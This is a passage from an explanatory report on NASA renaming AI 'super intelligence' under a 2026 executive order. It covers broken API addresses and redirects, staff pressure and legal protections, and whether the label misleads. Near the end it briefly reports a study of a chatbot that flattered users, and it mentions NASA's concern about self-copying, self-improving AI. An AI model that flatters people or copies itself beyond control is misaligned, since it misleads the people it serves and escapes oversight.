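It is also unclear whether the address was NASA's own or shared with other agencies. Ask Sage's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists separate addresses for defence users, civilian agencies and commercial customers, and mentions others for particular customers without naming them. According to its listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the company sells the platform as a shared service, as a separate space for one customer, or as software on the customer's own machines.

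The address seems more likely to be NASA's own. The shared civilian address is on Ask Sage's domain, which ends in ".ai", so NASA couldn't rename it alone. The defence address is on the Army's domain and has "genai" in the middle. If NASA has a similar address, it had a reason to change it and could do so by a date it chose. But Trump's order applies to every civilian agency in the executive branch, so BigBear.ai could have been planning a new shared address, with NASA merely putting the change in its calendar. The company was already changing names for its own reasons. ExecutiveBiz reported that it was retiring the Ask Sage brand for defence customers.

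If the address was NASA's own, the change would mostly put NASA's programs at risk, and NASA could decide how long to keep the old address working. If NASA shared it with other agencies, their programs could fail too, and BigBear.ai would make that decision.

### What happens when a program calls the old address

In a hypothetical example, an engineer has written a short script that runs at two every morning. It collects the previous day's test reports, has Ask Sage summarise each one and emails the summaries to twelve colleagues. The script uses the made-up address "ai-tools.example", which the agency replaces with "si-tools.example".

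According to Ask Sage's *REST Endpoints*, the script first has to send an email address and an API key, which is a long password for software, to get an access token. It then sends its question, along with the token, to a different address. Both addresses contain the name that identifies the installation, so the engineer has to correct it in both places. Ask Sage also warns users to send requests to the same installation that issued the token.

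The script first has to find the server. Computers reach each other by numerical address, and the Domain Name System translates names into those addresses. If the agency has deleted the server's old name, the lookup fails and the script stops with an error.

The request may also have to pass a firewall. Some networks let their machines contact only destinations on an approved list, called an allowlist. Even after an engineer fixes the script, the firewall can block the new name until security staff add it to the list. If the allowlist uses numeric IP addresses instead of names, a new name for the same server causes no trouble.

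Next, the server has to prove its identity with a security certificate, which lists the names it is valid for. Suppose the agency keeps the old name in the directory but installs a certificate that covers only the new one. The script connects to "ai-tools.example", receives a certificate for "si-tools.example" and ends the connection. This is the correct behavior, since the script can't distinguish a renamed server from an impostor.

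A name change can also disrupt logins. The engineer's old API key should still work if the new name leads to the same installation, but the engineer may need a new key if the agency has moved to a new one. Signing in through a browser can fail for a different reason. Many organisations use a central sign-on service that sends users back only to addresses it has on file. Until someone registers the new address, a user can enter the right password and still get an error.

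Stored copies of the address are the hardest part to deal with. Ask Sage's *Codex Integration* tells users to paste a block of settings for a coding assistant, including the Army installation's address, into a file on their own computer. A NASA developer with a similar file would have a private copy that the Office of the Chief Information Officer might never find. Other copies may be in training slides, help pages and bookmarks.

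Correcting the script takes a minute once somebody knows what is wrong. But the engineer who wrote it may have left, and the twelve colleagues may take a few days to notice that the emails have stopped. A script written to continue after an error would be worse, because it might send an email with no summaries, and readers could conclude that there had been no tests.

### Why a redirect may not be enough

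When someone clicks an old link in a browser, the server can reply with a redirect, a short message that contains a code number and the new address. The browser then goes to the new address automatically. This works well because the browser opens a page with a kind of request called GET, which normally carries no content that could be lost when the request is sent again.

The script uses a different kind of request, called POST, to send first the email address and API key, then the question. The HTTP standard, which sets the rules for web traffic, allows programs to follow redirects automatically but doesn't require it. The command-line tool curl, which Ask Sage uses in its sample code, follows redirects only if the user adds an option, and the samples leave that option out. A script copied from them would receive the redirect but not follow it.

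Software that follows the redirect can still lose the data it was sending. If the server responds with code 301 ("moved permanently"), the standard allows a program to change a POST request, which carries data, to a GET request, which normally doesn't, when it tries the new address. Requests, a popular Python library, does this, so the example script's request would reach the new address without the email address or key. Ask Sage lists both the token request and the main query as POST only, so the server would probably reject the GET request.

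Code 308 also means that something has moved permanently, but the standard forbids programs to change a POST into a GET after receiving it. An agency that wants to help scripts should therefore choose 308, but it wouldn't help a script that ignores redirects or one whose firewall blocks the new address. As a safety measure, the standard also advises programs to consider dropping login details when they follow a redirect, so the new address could refuse a script's request.

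A redirect also works only while the old address does, because the script has to look up the old name and accept its certificate before the server can send the script to the new address.

### Web pages and JPL's AI group

Changing the address of an ordinary web page, as planned for JPL's AI group, is a milder case. Research groups often post copies of their papers on their websites, and other researchers cite those copies by address. If JPL switched off the old address, those citations would lead to an error page, as would bookmarks and links from university course pages. JPL can correct the links on its own pages but not those in journal articles already published.

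Almost all of these readers use browsers, so redirects would solve most of the problem. If JPL keeps the rest of each page's address the same, one rule can send every old link to the new address. JPL would have to keep that rule for many years because people go on reading old papers. The old name would also stay in the internet's directory, but visitors would see it only in their old links. Dinner quotes no NASA rule against redirects, and it would be hard to argue that a redirect acknowledges the term "artificial intelligence" in the way that "formerly known as AI" does.

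### How NASA could avoid the damage

The safest remedy for Ask Sage is to run both addresses for a few months. Both names lead to the same server and the certificate covers both, so every old script keeps working while its owner updates it. Administrators can check the server's logs for accounts that still use the old name and write to those people directly. Before removing the old address, some operators also switch it off for an hour to find anyone who ignored the messages.

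The last step needs care. If an old name still points to a cloud server the agency no longer rents, an outsider may be able to take over the server's address and receive the API keys that forgotten scripts still send there.

Users also need notice of the change, and NASA's rules on wording could get in the way. A useful notice has to give the old address exactly, including any "ai" in it, because people will search their files for that address. NASA's staff had instructions not to mention the old term even briefly, though a sensible manager would surely allow it here.

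NASA could have avoided the risk by changing the name on the screen and keeping the address the same, as companies often do when they rename a product. An address that only programs and employees use doesn't affect the public image of AI. The technical risk came at least partly from NASA's decision to apply the order to computer systems.

Besides promising to keep its systems working, NASA said it would make the technical changes through established internal procedures, according to UA.News. That is compatible with the schedule's warning, since a change can break old integrations without lasting harm if their owners fix them in time. But the assurance was general, and NASA didn't say that it would keep the old Ask Sage address running, which would have been the most useful detail for programmers.

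### What it might cost

UA.News gives no estimate of the cost, and Dinner couldn't have reported an outage because he wrote his article more than six weeks before the change was due. The change would mainly take staff time. For example, if 50 scripts each took two hours to find, correct and test, the work would take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks for one person. That is small for an agency of NASA's size. The work would take longer if there were thousands of scripts, or if each needed a security review before it could use the new address.

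NASA may also have to make these changes more than once, because Trump could adopt another term or a later president could restore the old one. Murphy said in October that NASA plans to expand its use of APIs, MeriTalk reported, so more programs would probably depend on fixed addresses by then. He wants better connections between wind tunnels, computing systems and engineering databases. NASA would not have to change the addresses again if they contained neither "AI" nor "SI".

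The deadline for the Ask Sage change was 30 November, the Monday after Thanksgiving. If the old address stopped working, a script that runs every night would fail almost at once, but one that prepares a quarterly report might not fail until January.

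## How much pressure came from NASA's administrator, and what could staff do?

Isaacman may well have wanted the change made quickly, but only one anonymous employee has said that he pressed for it. Most of the other evidence is equally consistent with him simply doing his job. Trump's order explains why NASA changed its vocabulary but not why it moved so fast, because Trump set no deadline. Somebody still had to decide that job titles and the main AI pages would come first, within about ten days.

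### The case that Isaacman pushed

The employee told Dinner that the pressure came from "the administrator himself", which is more specific than blaming headquarters or management, but the other evidence of his involvement is circumstantial.

On the day of the signing, Isaacman attended a White House lunch called the "Super Intelligence Luncheon", according to the Italian news agency AGI's account of the seating plan, *Chi si è seduto al tavolo di Trump con i boss dell'IA* (2026). But many others attended too. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) lists 31 confirmed guests, including the vice president, the treasury and commerce secretaries and the director of national intelligence. Neither account mentions any discussion of how agencies would carry out the renaming.

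Two days later, at the briefing after the Crew-13 launch, someone asked Isaacman for his opinion of AI. He said he had been honoured to join the lunch and had told the other guests he was "the space guy", then added that super intelligence could "change the course of civilizations". WKNO's *NASA's SpaceX Crew-13 Postlaunch News Conference (Oct. 1, 2026)* (2026) also lists two senior NASA spaceflight managers on the panel. Any NASA communicator who watched would have learned that the head of the agency now used the term "super intelligence".

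In mid-September, Isaacman publicly backed Trump's case for developing AI fast, saying that the worst choice would be to fall behind and that the technology could change civilisations, according to Semana's *La peor elección* (2026). By 1 October he held the same opinion but called the technology "super intelligence" instead of AI.

He is also visibly close to Trump. In December 2025 he said he had spoken with Trump about space "at least four or five times" before Trump nominated him again, SpacePolicyOnline reported. At an Oval Office event in April, Trump said picking him was a "great choice" and joked about Isaacman's ears, according to *Trump invited the Artemis 2 moon astronauts to the Oval Office*. On 30 August, Trump made a surprise call to a press conference about the launch of NASA's Roman Space Telescope. On 8 October, the day before the first date in NASA's schedule, Isaacman was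 due to appear on stage with Kratsios at a White House science summit.

An administrator who gets on well with the president may be keen to please him, but is also better placed than most to ask for more time or a sensible exception. Isaacman had other reasons to be careful. Trump had withdrawn his nomination once, and the White House had proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24.3% before Congress kept it roughly level. Adopting a new name is an easy way for an agency in that position to show loyalty.

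### Would another administrator have done the same?

Most of the pressure probably came from the White House, which began pushing the new term a week before the order was issued. The day after Trump announced the term at the United Nations, Kratsios used it nine times in a 573-word speech, according to *Super Intelligence Has Arrived!* (Cowing, 2026). He also introduced the technology as "formerly known as AI", almost exactly the phrase that NASA later barred its staff from using. Keith Cowing, a former NASA biologist who edits the independent site NASA Watch, was already asking when NASA would have to start changing its websites.

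NASA had also purged terms under Janet Petro, its temporary leader in early 2025, ten months before Isaacman took office. After Trump's orders against diversity programmes, staff removed references to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility from internal and external communications. One employee called the job a massive undertaking because NASA had made inclusion a core value during Trump's first term, according to Wattles (2025), in *NASA staff asked to take 'inspiration' from DOGE as employees express concern*. The Navy, where Isaacman has no authority, also ordered its people to adopt "super intelligence" immediately.

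Isaacman's usual management style makes the employee's claim easier to believe and less remarkable. In a January directive to the workforce, he asked for "a bias toward action" and gave officials 30 or 60 days for most tasks, including 30 days for the Office of Communications to produce a plan for simplifying NASA's website (Cowing, 2026, *Isaacman's Prime Directive*). In February he set 30-day and 60-day deadlines for carrying out Trump's order on space policy (*Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA's Core Competencies*, 2026). By those standards, 85 days to finish the renaming is fairly generous, but ten days for the first phase is short.

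In a note to all staff on 20 September, Administrator Jared Isaacman wrote that he and his deputies were "putting pressure on the suppliers" to deliver valves and other rocket parts on time (Cowing, 2026, *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA*). Under an administrator who works this way, an employee could truthfully report pressure over many things.

Weak evidence suggests that Isaacman didn't press for speed. He tends to sign what he cares about, as he did with the January and February directives, but two offices issued the schedule for the new terms. Dinner doesn't mention any message from him to the whole agency about it. He could still have pressed for speed in meetings or phone calls.

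The order would probably have produced most of the change under any administrator, with Isaacman's enthusiasm making it somewhat faster or stricter. Dated drafts of the schedule would be the best test. If OCOMM and OCIO first proposed a January deadline and moved it earlier after a message from his office, the employee was right about the cause as well as the mood. If the White House sent NASA the dates, Isaacman was passing on its pressure. Requests from his office for progress reports would also help, as would a second witness from the technical side of the agency.

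Anyone can request such records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold internal discussion that preceded a decision, and that exemption might cover the drafts. Isaacman could also answer the question himself, but he does not appear to have responded publicly to the employee's claim by early December.

### What NASA's leaders already wanted from AI

Before Trump renamed AI, NASA's leadership had been pressing staff about it for more practical reasons. In September, Deputy Administrator Matt Anderson announced a directive on data, software and AI. Cowing (2026) published Anderson's note to staff in *Treating Data and Software as Strategic Assets and Accelerating AI* on 21 September, the day before Trump's speech at the United Nations.

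Anderson complained that NASA keeps the same information in a dozen places, repeats security reviews, and lets successful trials stall before they reach a mission. A programme manager checking a supply chain, or an engineer comparing a result with flight data, could wait weeks or months for data that NASA already had. His remedy was to share data by default with NASA users who have the right clearance. Protections for export-controlled and other restricted information would apply when somebody tried to open it, so offices would no longer have to negotiate access case by case.

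He also gave the Chief Data and AI Officer authority over data and AI across the agency and created a Data and AI Governance Board, which Anderson would chair. Every centre, mission directorate and staff office had to appoint a Senior Data and AI Official. NASA would also build an Enterprise Data and AI Platform to hold its important data and software in one searchable place.

Eight days after Cowing published the note, Trump signed an order that made all four names outdated. Some offices may have had to rename their senior official's position before choosing someone to fill it. Because of the order, Kevin Murphy's new title includes "super intelligence."

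Anderson told staff that the directive was "not a compliance exercise", although he also cited Trump's earlier AI orders as a basis for it. The renaming, however, was little more than a compliance exercise. It did not shorten the engineer's wait for flight data, and it probably took time from some of the technical staff whose help Anderson needed. That may explain part of the frustration, since NASA's leaders told employees to relabel web pages just after telling them to cut duplicated work.

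### The meeting and the idea box

One participant in the recorded meeting thought science communicators had a responsibility to "raise our hand" about the confusion they expected. An employee told Dinner that colleagues were avoiding the term "AI" the way most Harry Potter characters avoid saying "Voldemort" and superstitious actors avoid saying "Macbeth" in a theatre.

The managers in the room couldn't overrule the president, and probably couldn't change the schedule either. One of the people leading the meeting still recommended the anonymous "idea box", saying that using it "will not hurt".

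The box has had some effect before. Anderson wrote that NASA had received more than 1,400 submissions through it and similar channels, all asking for better data infrastructure, and he presented his directive as the answer. But NASA's leaders already wanted better data infrastructure and had the power to provide it. Isaacman doesn't have the power to exempt NASA from an executive order.

The administrator can change the parts that NASA added. He could drop the advice against "automation", allow "formerly known as AI" for a few months, or keep the Ask Sage address as it is. Employees would have a better chance asking for one of these than objecting to the name itself. NASA later put a notice on its AI explainer that gave some staff what they had wanted, but the idea box probably wasn't the reason, since other agencies posted much the same text.

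Staff can also reach Isaacman more directly. In his January directive he reminded them of a feedback form whose answers he receives "without any filters", and he has held town halls at NASA's centres. Dinner credits him with a culture that seems to let employees raise concerns without reprisal. According to Dinner, some centres "did not always feel as open" under the interim leaders of 2025, Petro and then Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy.

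The contrast is partly fair, but an anonymous form is weak evidence for it because Petro had one too. Cowing (2025) reports in *Janet Petro Wants Your Efficiency Ideas* that in April 2025 she invited staff to submit ideas anonymously, within about a week, for savings to include in NASA's plan for Trump's "Workforce Optimization Initiative". Cowing wrote that employees were then living with an "ever present fear of being fired". People who expect layoffs will read a request for efficiency ideas differently from people who feel secure, even if the forms look the same.

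The 2026 meeting is better evidence of openness, because employees criticised the policy in front of their managers and a manager encouraged them to take it further. But at least one person also gave recordings to a reporter, and the employees who spoke to Dinner did so anonymously. They evidently didn't think the internal channels were enough, or didn't trust the agency to take public criticism well.

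### What protects an employee who objects

Complaining about the new term is much safer than refusing to use it. Federal law protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. No one has pointed to one that using "super intelligence" in a NASA press release would break, so an editor who kept writing "AI" could be disciplined for insubordination. The First Amendment wouldn't help much, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that it doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, and an editor's duties include choosing words.

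NASA has fairly liberal media rules, which it adopted in 2006 after the climate scientist James Hansen said its press officials had tried to stop him speaking freely. Employees may talk to reporters about their work, but should tell their supervisor and the press office beforehand if possible, or straight afterwards. Only designated officials may speak for NASA on policy. A rover engineer could therefore explain route-finding software to a newspaper and, speaking personally, call the new name silly. But NASA could treat secretly handing over an internal schedule as a breach.

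A scientific integrity policy protects research from political interference, such as an official's attempt to alter or suppress a finding. The name of a tool isn't a finding, so a complaint about "SI" alone would probably fail. A scientist would have a stronger case if a manager cut an accurate description of what the software did from a technical paper because the description mentioned automation. In May 2025, Trump told agencies to return to the integrity policies they had on 19 January 2021 until they wrote new ones, so a scientist's position depends partly on what NASA has adopted since.

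Many employees also lost their union's help. In August 2025, Trump took NASA and several other agencies out of the law that gives federal employees collective bargaining by declaring that they have intelligence or national security work "as a primary function". The wording led to headlines about NASA becoming a spy agency, but Joshua Pierson, an Army warrant officer and national security adviser, said in The Debrief's *New Executive Order Reclassifies NASA as an Intelligence and Security Agency* that the order gave NASA no legal authority to do intelligence work.

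At a protest outside NASA headquarters that September, Monica Gorman, an officer of the union for engineers and scientists at the Goddard centre, said union representation had protected her from "unfair retaliation". Tangermann reported in *Trump Executive Order Quietly Declared That NASA Is Now a Spy Agency* that several lawsuits were already challenging Trump's removal of union rights across the government. Unless a court or Congress restores those rights at NASA, employees who think a manager punished them for objecting can't rely on a union contract to take the dispute to an outside arbitrator. A union probably couldn't have stopped the renaming, but it could have defended employees who complained about it.

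Whistleblower law is separate from union rights, and Trump's August order didn't repeal it. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a breach of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of money, an abuse of authority or a serious danger to the public. They may go to the press if no statute forbids the disclosure and the information isn't officially secret. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an agency's own regulations don't count as a statutory ban, so breaking NASA's media rules would not by itself remove this protection.

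It is less clear whether the schedule reveals any wrongdoing. Congress excluded ordinary disagreements over lawful policy decisions, and disliking the new name looks like one. In 2012 it extended the act to disclosures about attempts to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress" technical information. That might cover a complaint that "super intelligence" misdescribes an image filter, but only if the employee also reasonably believes that the distortion breaks the law or amounts to one of the other serious abuses the act covers. A few weeks of relabelling and some broken scripts would be unlikely to qualify, but hiding a safety problem to protect the new wording might.

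JPL's staff have less legal protection because they work for Caltech, a NASA contractor. A separate law protects employees of NASA contractors who report serious wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, or certain other authorities, including the contractor's own investigators. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, so a JPL employee who gave the same schedule to Space.com could not rely on it, even if the schedule had revealed a crime.

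## Does calling AI "super intelligence" mislead people?

The term "super intelligence" probably misleads some people about some of NASA's systems, although nobody appears to have tested it in an experiment. The risk is greatest when the term appears without an explanation of what the software does, as in a headline or a job title.

The participant who objected in the recorded meeting wanted to tell NASA's leaders, "Hey, this is going to confuse people," according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. "Super intelligence" already had another meaning, and NASA's communicators couldn't tell readers that the agency now used it for AI. Either problem alone would be manageable. Scientists often give a familiar word an unusual meaning, but they define it on the first page. An organisation can also change a name without explanation if the new name doesn't already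 mean something else.

The confusion is hardest to avoid in speech, including the media interviews NASA's rules cover, because "super intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same. Even in writing, UA.News spelled NASA's term as one word.

### The researchers' meaning

The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design an even better one, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to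 keep it under control.

In "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its usual modern definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the word to a wide audience.

Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligent system has to be far better than people at nearly everything. A chess program that beats every human player doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. A system that matched a good scientist in every field wouldn't qualify either, because it wouldn't be far better than people.

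AI companies have mostly used "superintelligence" for something they hope to build. When OpenAI's leaders wrote about governing superintelligence in 2023, they meant future systems dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly what people can. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Meta put its AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. By then, however, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was also promising "personal superintelligence", which sounded more like a very good assistant than a system beyond AGI.

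Some companies also took up Trump's version in 2026. Elon Musk used the new term in Trump's presence, Tom's Hardware reported. On the day Trump signed the order, the leaders of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter. The accord contains voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models, which are the most capable models. The order's definition is much broader and includes email filters. A company can now sign an accord that calls existing AI "super intelligence" while telling investors that it hopes to build superintelligence one day.

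Some politicians still use "superintelligence" as Bostrom did. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban its development, with penalties like those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Someone who knew the term only from NASA might think they wanted to ban a rover's navigation software. The opposite mistake could matter more. Someone who has read that "super intelligence" schedules telescopes may wonder why anyone fears the kind Bostrom described.

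### NASA's own vocabulary

NASA staff had drawn the same distinction five years earlier. *NASA Framework for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLarney, Gawdiak et al., April 2021) defined AI as "any computerized capability to perceive, reason, learn, and act" and divided it into levels. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) works below human ability overall, though it may beat people at particular tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) works at human level, and artificial super intelligence (ASI) surpasses it. The framework also stated, "As of publication, all AI is ANI."

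Under the new rules, that sentence would become "all SI is ANI", meaning all super intelligence works below human ability. NASA doesn't have to make the change, because the framework is a dated document. But McLarney and colleagues expected NASA to update it regularly, and the next version will need new names for the levels. The original sentence is also harder to defend now that a single model can write code, summarise papers and plan a rover's route.

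In an appendix on the more distant future, McLarney and colleagues considered what artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence might require of NASA. They wanted stricter testing for more capable or more interconnected systems, and safeguards against systems that copy and improve themselves, which at worst might use up all the electric and electronic capacity on Earth. They advised treating increasingly complex AI with respect, in case its more intelligent successors resented how people had behaved, and they discussed astronauts who might merge with AI to survive long flights. NASA's current term, "super intelligence", gives almost the same name as artificial superintelligence to the machine learning system that one NASA centre has used to count free parking spaces.

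NASA's press office had blurred the distinction before Trump did. In 2024, when a reporter asked about the framework, deputy news chief Jennifer Dooren replied that its terms had evolved and that AGI and ASI "could now be viewed as generative AI", according to FedScoop's *NASA appears to step back from the term 'artificial general intelligence'*. That was a poor comparison, because "generative" describes what a system produces, while the other two terms describe how capable it is. Even a program that draws bad pictures is generative AI. But the statement didn't replace the framework, which NASA presents on its AI ethics page as a guide for its staff.

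David Salvagnini, who became NASA's chief AI officer in 2024, also preferred another term to "artificial intelligence". He told Hurley, in *How NASA's new officer is helping to launch generative AI*, that he liked to say "augmented intelligence" because a person remains accountable for the work whether or not AI helped with it. Trump's term draws attention to the machine rather than to that person.

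### The 2023 audit

NASA also had trouble deciding what counted as AI. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Its Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2023) found that the agency had three definitions: one in the 2021 framework, one in a 2022 Responsible AI Plan, and one on an internal website for staff who worked on AI and machine learning.

The definitions were similar, but small differences could decide whether a project counted. Only the plan's definition included the word "robot", which could affect whether staff reported a program as AI or as robotic process automation (scripts that carry out routine office tasks). Because the framework referred to "capabilities" and the website to "computer systems", one office might report a program and another the computer that ran it, so some projects could appear in the records twice.

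Staff told the auditors they relied on their own understanding of the term. One official would have reported any case in which a computer "was being taught to do something without specifying the task". Another thought each project manager should decide.

NASA took two years to compile its first list of AI uses, which it submitted in March 2022. By October the list had shrunk by 84%. Officials explained that they had removed planned and proposed projects, so the drop doesn't measure how much staff disagreed about the definition. NASA also couldn't total its AI spending without asking every project, because its financial system didn't label that spending. The auditors expected similar trouble with any future federal security rules for AI, since an agency can't easily apply those rules to systems it hasn't identified.

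The auditors recommended that NASA adopt one definition of AI, use it for the agency's AI inventory, find a way to classify AI systems for security purposes, and track AI spending. NASA agreed wholly or partly with each recommendation and described what it planned to do. The auditors said they would close the recommendations once they had verified the work. NASA has since appointed a chief AI officer and built an inventory of more than 400 uses, but neither step shows that it settled on one definition.

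Trump's order doesn't clearly solve the problem. It defines "super intelligence" using the definition Congress enacted in the 2020 act. NASA's Responsible AI Plan took its definition from an order Trump signed in December 2020, which borrowed from a 2018 defence law that mentions robots. The new name doesn't help an engineer decide whether a borderline program belongs in the inventory.

### A telescope scheduler and a Mars rover

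NASA began using a program called SPIKE to schedule telescope observations as early as 1990, Hurley writes. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs Hubble's science programme, developed it for that telescope. Astronomers request far more observations than anyone could comfortably schedule by hand, and each request has conditions. The Earth mustn't block the target, the telescope mustn't point too near the Sun, and some observations have to follow others after a fixed interval. SPIKE can start with a rough timetable, look for broken conditions, and move observations to times with fewer conflicts.

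SPIKE fits the core of the statutory definition. It runs on a machine, people set its objectives, and its recommendations affect where a real telescope points. Congress also described AI as perceiving its environment, which describes SPIKE only loosely, since it receives lists of requests and orbit predictions. But SPIKE turns those inputs into a model and uses the model to work out options. A NASA writer could therefore call it "super intelligence" today.

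SPIKE isn't close to being superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. It may well make a better timetable than a person could, and much faster, but it can't do anything else. The White House bases its case for the name on today's most advanced systems, and SPIKE is 36 years old.

The Perseverance rover is a more interesting case because its abilities have grown. *AI for Science*, a March presentation by Carolyn Mercer, chief technologist for NASA's science directorate, shows three of its drives together (Mercer, 2026). In June 2021, the rover stopped itself before it reached a rock. In April 2023, its AutoNav software steered it around hazards. On 8 December 2025, it drove a route planned by a generative vision-language model. Such a model works with both images and text, so it can describe a picture or, as here, propose a route.

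AutoNav easily meets the statutory definition because it is route-finding software. Like SPIKE, it does not meet Bostrom's definition because it does only one job. The vision-language model also meets the statutory definition, since it recommended a route towards a goal that people had chosen.

The model is harder to place on the researchers' scale. Models of this kind can do many different jobs, so "narrow" no longer obviously fits. But human drivers had planned Perseverance's routes for years, so planning one doesn't show that a machine far exceeds the best human minds, even in that field. Tom's Hardware argued that current frontier models are nowhere near superintelligence. People can reasonably disagree about the most capable systems of late 2026, but NASA's labelling problem remains either way, because the agency has to use the same name for SPIKE.

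A reader who saw the headline "Super intelligence plans Mars rover's route" might conclude that NASA had given control of the rover to a machine smarter than its engineers, or that nobody needed to check the plan. "AI plans Mars rover's route" is also vague, but it doesn't imply that the machine is superior to the people who run the mission.

### How good is the reply?

NASA hasn't publicly answered its communicators' objection in detail, but a reasonable defence of the new name is that names drift from their original meanings. "Computer" was once a job title at NASA for people, many of them women, who worked out flight paths by hand. The word now refers to a machine, and nobody is confused by it. If everyone adopts "super intelligence", it may also come to mean ordinary software.

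The comparison with "computer" is weaker than it looks, because that word changed meaning over decades as machines took over the work, and anyone could explain the new meaning. Federal agencies had to adopt "super intelligence" in one evening, while researchers, companies and members of Congress were still using "superintelligence" to mean something else. Most people outside the government also still say "AI", so it might take a long time for the new name to stop misleading people, if it ever does.

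Defenders can also point out that the legal definition hasn't changed. A company's lawyer can look up the statute and see that it covers the same systems, but this does little to keep a schoolteacher reading about Mars from being misled. Even companies could have problems, according to Wiley's lawyers, if federal terms diverge from those in international standards and state laws.

NASA's best defence is that its writers can still use specific terms such as "machine learning", "large language models" or "chatbot". But these terms don't cover everything. SPIKE, for example, doesn't learn from data, work with language or chat. A writer could accurately call it "scheduling software", but that wouldn't tell readers that it is an early use of AI.

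NASA also promised to communicate "accurately and transparently", and it already had a standard for this. McLarney and colleagues wrote that NASA's solutions "must clearly state if, when, and how an AI system is involved". A person who doesn't know that "super intelligence" means AI learns none of this from the name. NASA's later notice on its AI explainer cites the executive order by number. This is an improvement, because readers can look up the order and find the definition. But most people won't look up an executive order to understand a press release, and adding "formerly known as AI" would have made that unnecessary.

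NASA can still keep its promise within its own rules if its writers describe what each system did, how well it worked and who checked the result. This is easier in a long article than in a headline.

### Experiments on names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on whether a system's name changes how people judge it. In one, 397 people, most of them in Britain, each saw one of ten names, such as "algorithm", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence", with no description of the system.

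The names accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18% in how competent it seemed, and 14% in how humanlike. People thought "artificial intelligence" more competent than a "decision support system" or a "sophisticated statistical model", and more humanlike than most of the others.

The same people also judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The name made no significant difference to these judgments. This result is the closest to NASA's case, because superintelligence is defined by comparison with people. It suggests that an impressive name doesn't automatically persuade people that a machine can outdo them.

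But none of the ten names implied that a system was better than a human, and "super" comes close to implying that. Langer and colleagues also suspected that the question masked differences between the names, because people asked to compare a system with a human may treat every name as "not a human".

In their other experiment, 622 people read about a human manager, or a system given one of six names, assigning a maintenance job or evaluating an employee. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence" and thought it fairer, so the name that sounded most capable wasn't the most trusted. Ratings also depended on the task, with "sophisticated statistical model" rated best for evaluating an employee and worst for assigning a job. If "super intelligence" has a similar effect, it could make a system sound more capable but less trustworthy,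 which the White House doesn't want.

More recent work suggests that a label affects expectations more than results. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. The mouse never changed, but each student used it once as a plain mouse, once with supposed "predictive AI", and once with an AI system that supposedly read signals from their body.

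The students expected to perform better with the two imaginary AI systems (5.57 and 5.64 on a seven-point scale) than with the plain mouse (3.61). Their speed, accuracy and ratings of how hard the work was barely changed. The more elaborate story about body signals raised expectations no further than the simpler one. This suggests that a grander claim may add little once people hear "AI", but with 28 students the study could easily have missed a small extra effect. The researchers also changed much more than a name, inventing a whole technology for each condition, including fake pop-up messages.

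Wording seems to matter less when people read a full explanation. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, and compared each person's opinions before and after. Some read a version with humanlike wording, about how models "think" and make decisions. Others read the same material with plainer wording, about the "mechanisms" behind the models.

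They measured 13 outcomes, including worries about losing control of AI and beliefs about whether it would replace doctors and teachers. Across both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 results favoured little or no effect of the wording, and one was inconclusive. Two earlier studies they cite, from 2024 and 2025, also found no overall effect of humanlike or trust-related wording on how people judged AI products.

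A separate group of 97 people thought worse of AI's effect on society after reading articles about severe dangers from AI. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the reading had changed their opinion than if it hadn't. They also lost some confidence in safety testing, but that result is less certain because they answered different questions about testing before and after reading. Hou and colleagues analysed 815 responses in total and concluded that content probably matters more than style, at least in one sitting. They left open whether wording gradually affects people who see it for years, as most people would see NASA's new term.

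Explicitly labeling a technology as AI may do little to change how people see it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A plain notice that they were talking to AI didn't significantly change any measure of how they saw the chatbot. Warnings about flattery and its effects lowered trust slightly, but had limited influence on whether people took the chatbot's advice. Adding "formerly known as AI" to a NASA page might likewise not change readers' opinion of the technology, though it would clarify what the page was about.

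None of these experiments used "super intelligence", and none compared a term with a near-identical one that already meant something else. They also measured opinions and behaviour more than understanding, which was what worried NASA's communicators. A reader can have the same opinion of a rover after the change and still not know that "SI" means AI. The participants were mostly members of the public or students, so the results provide little evidence about whether the change would confuse scientists, as one NASA employee predicted.

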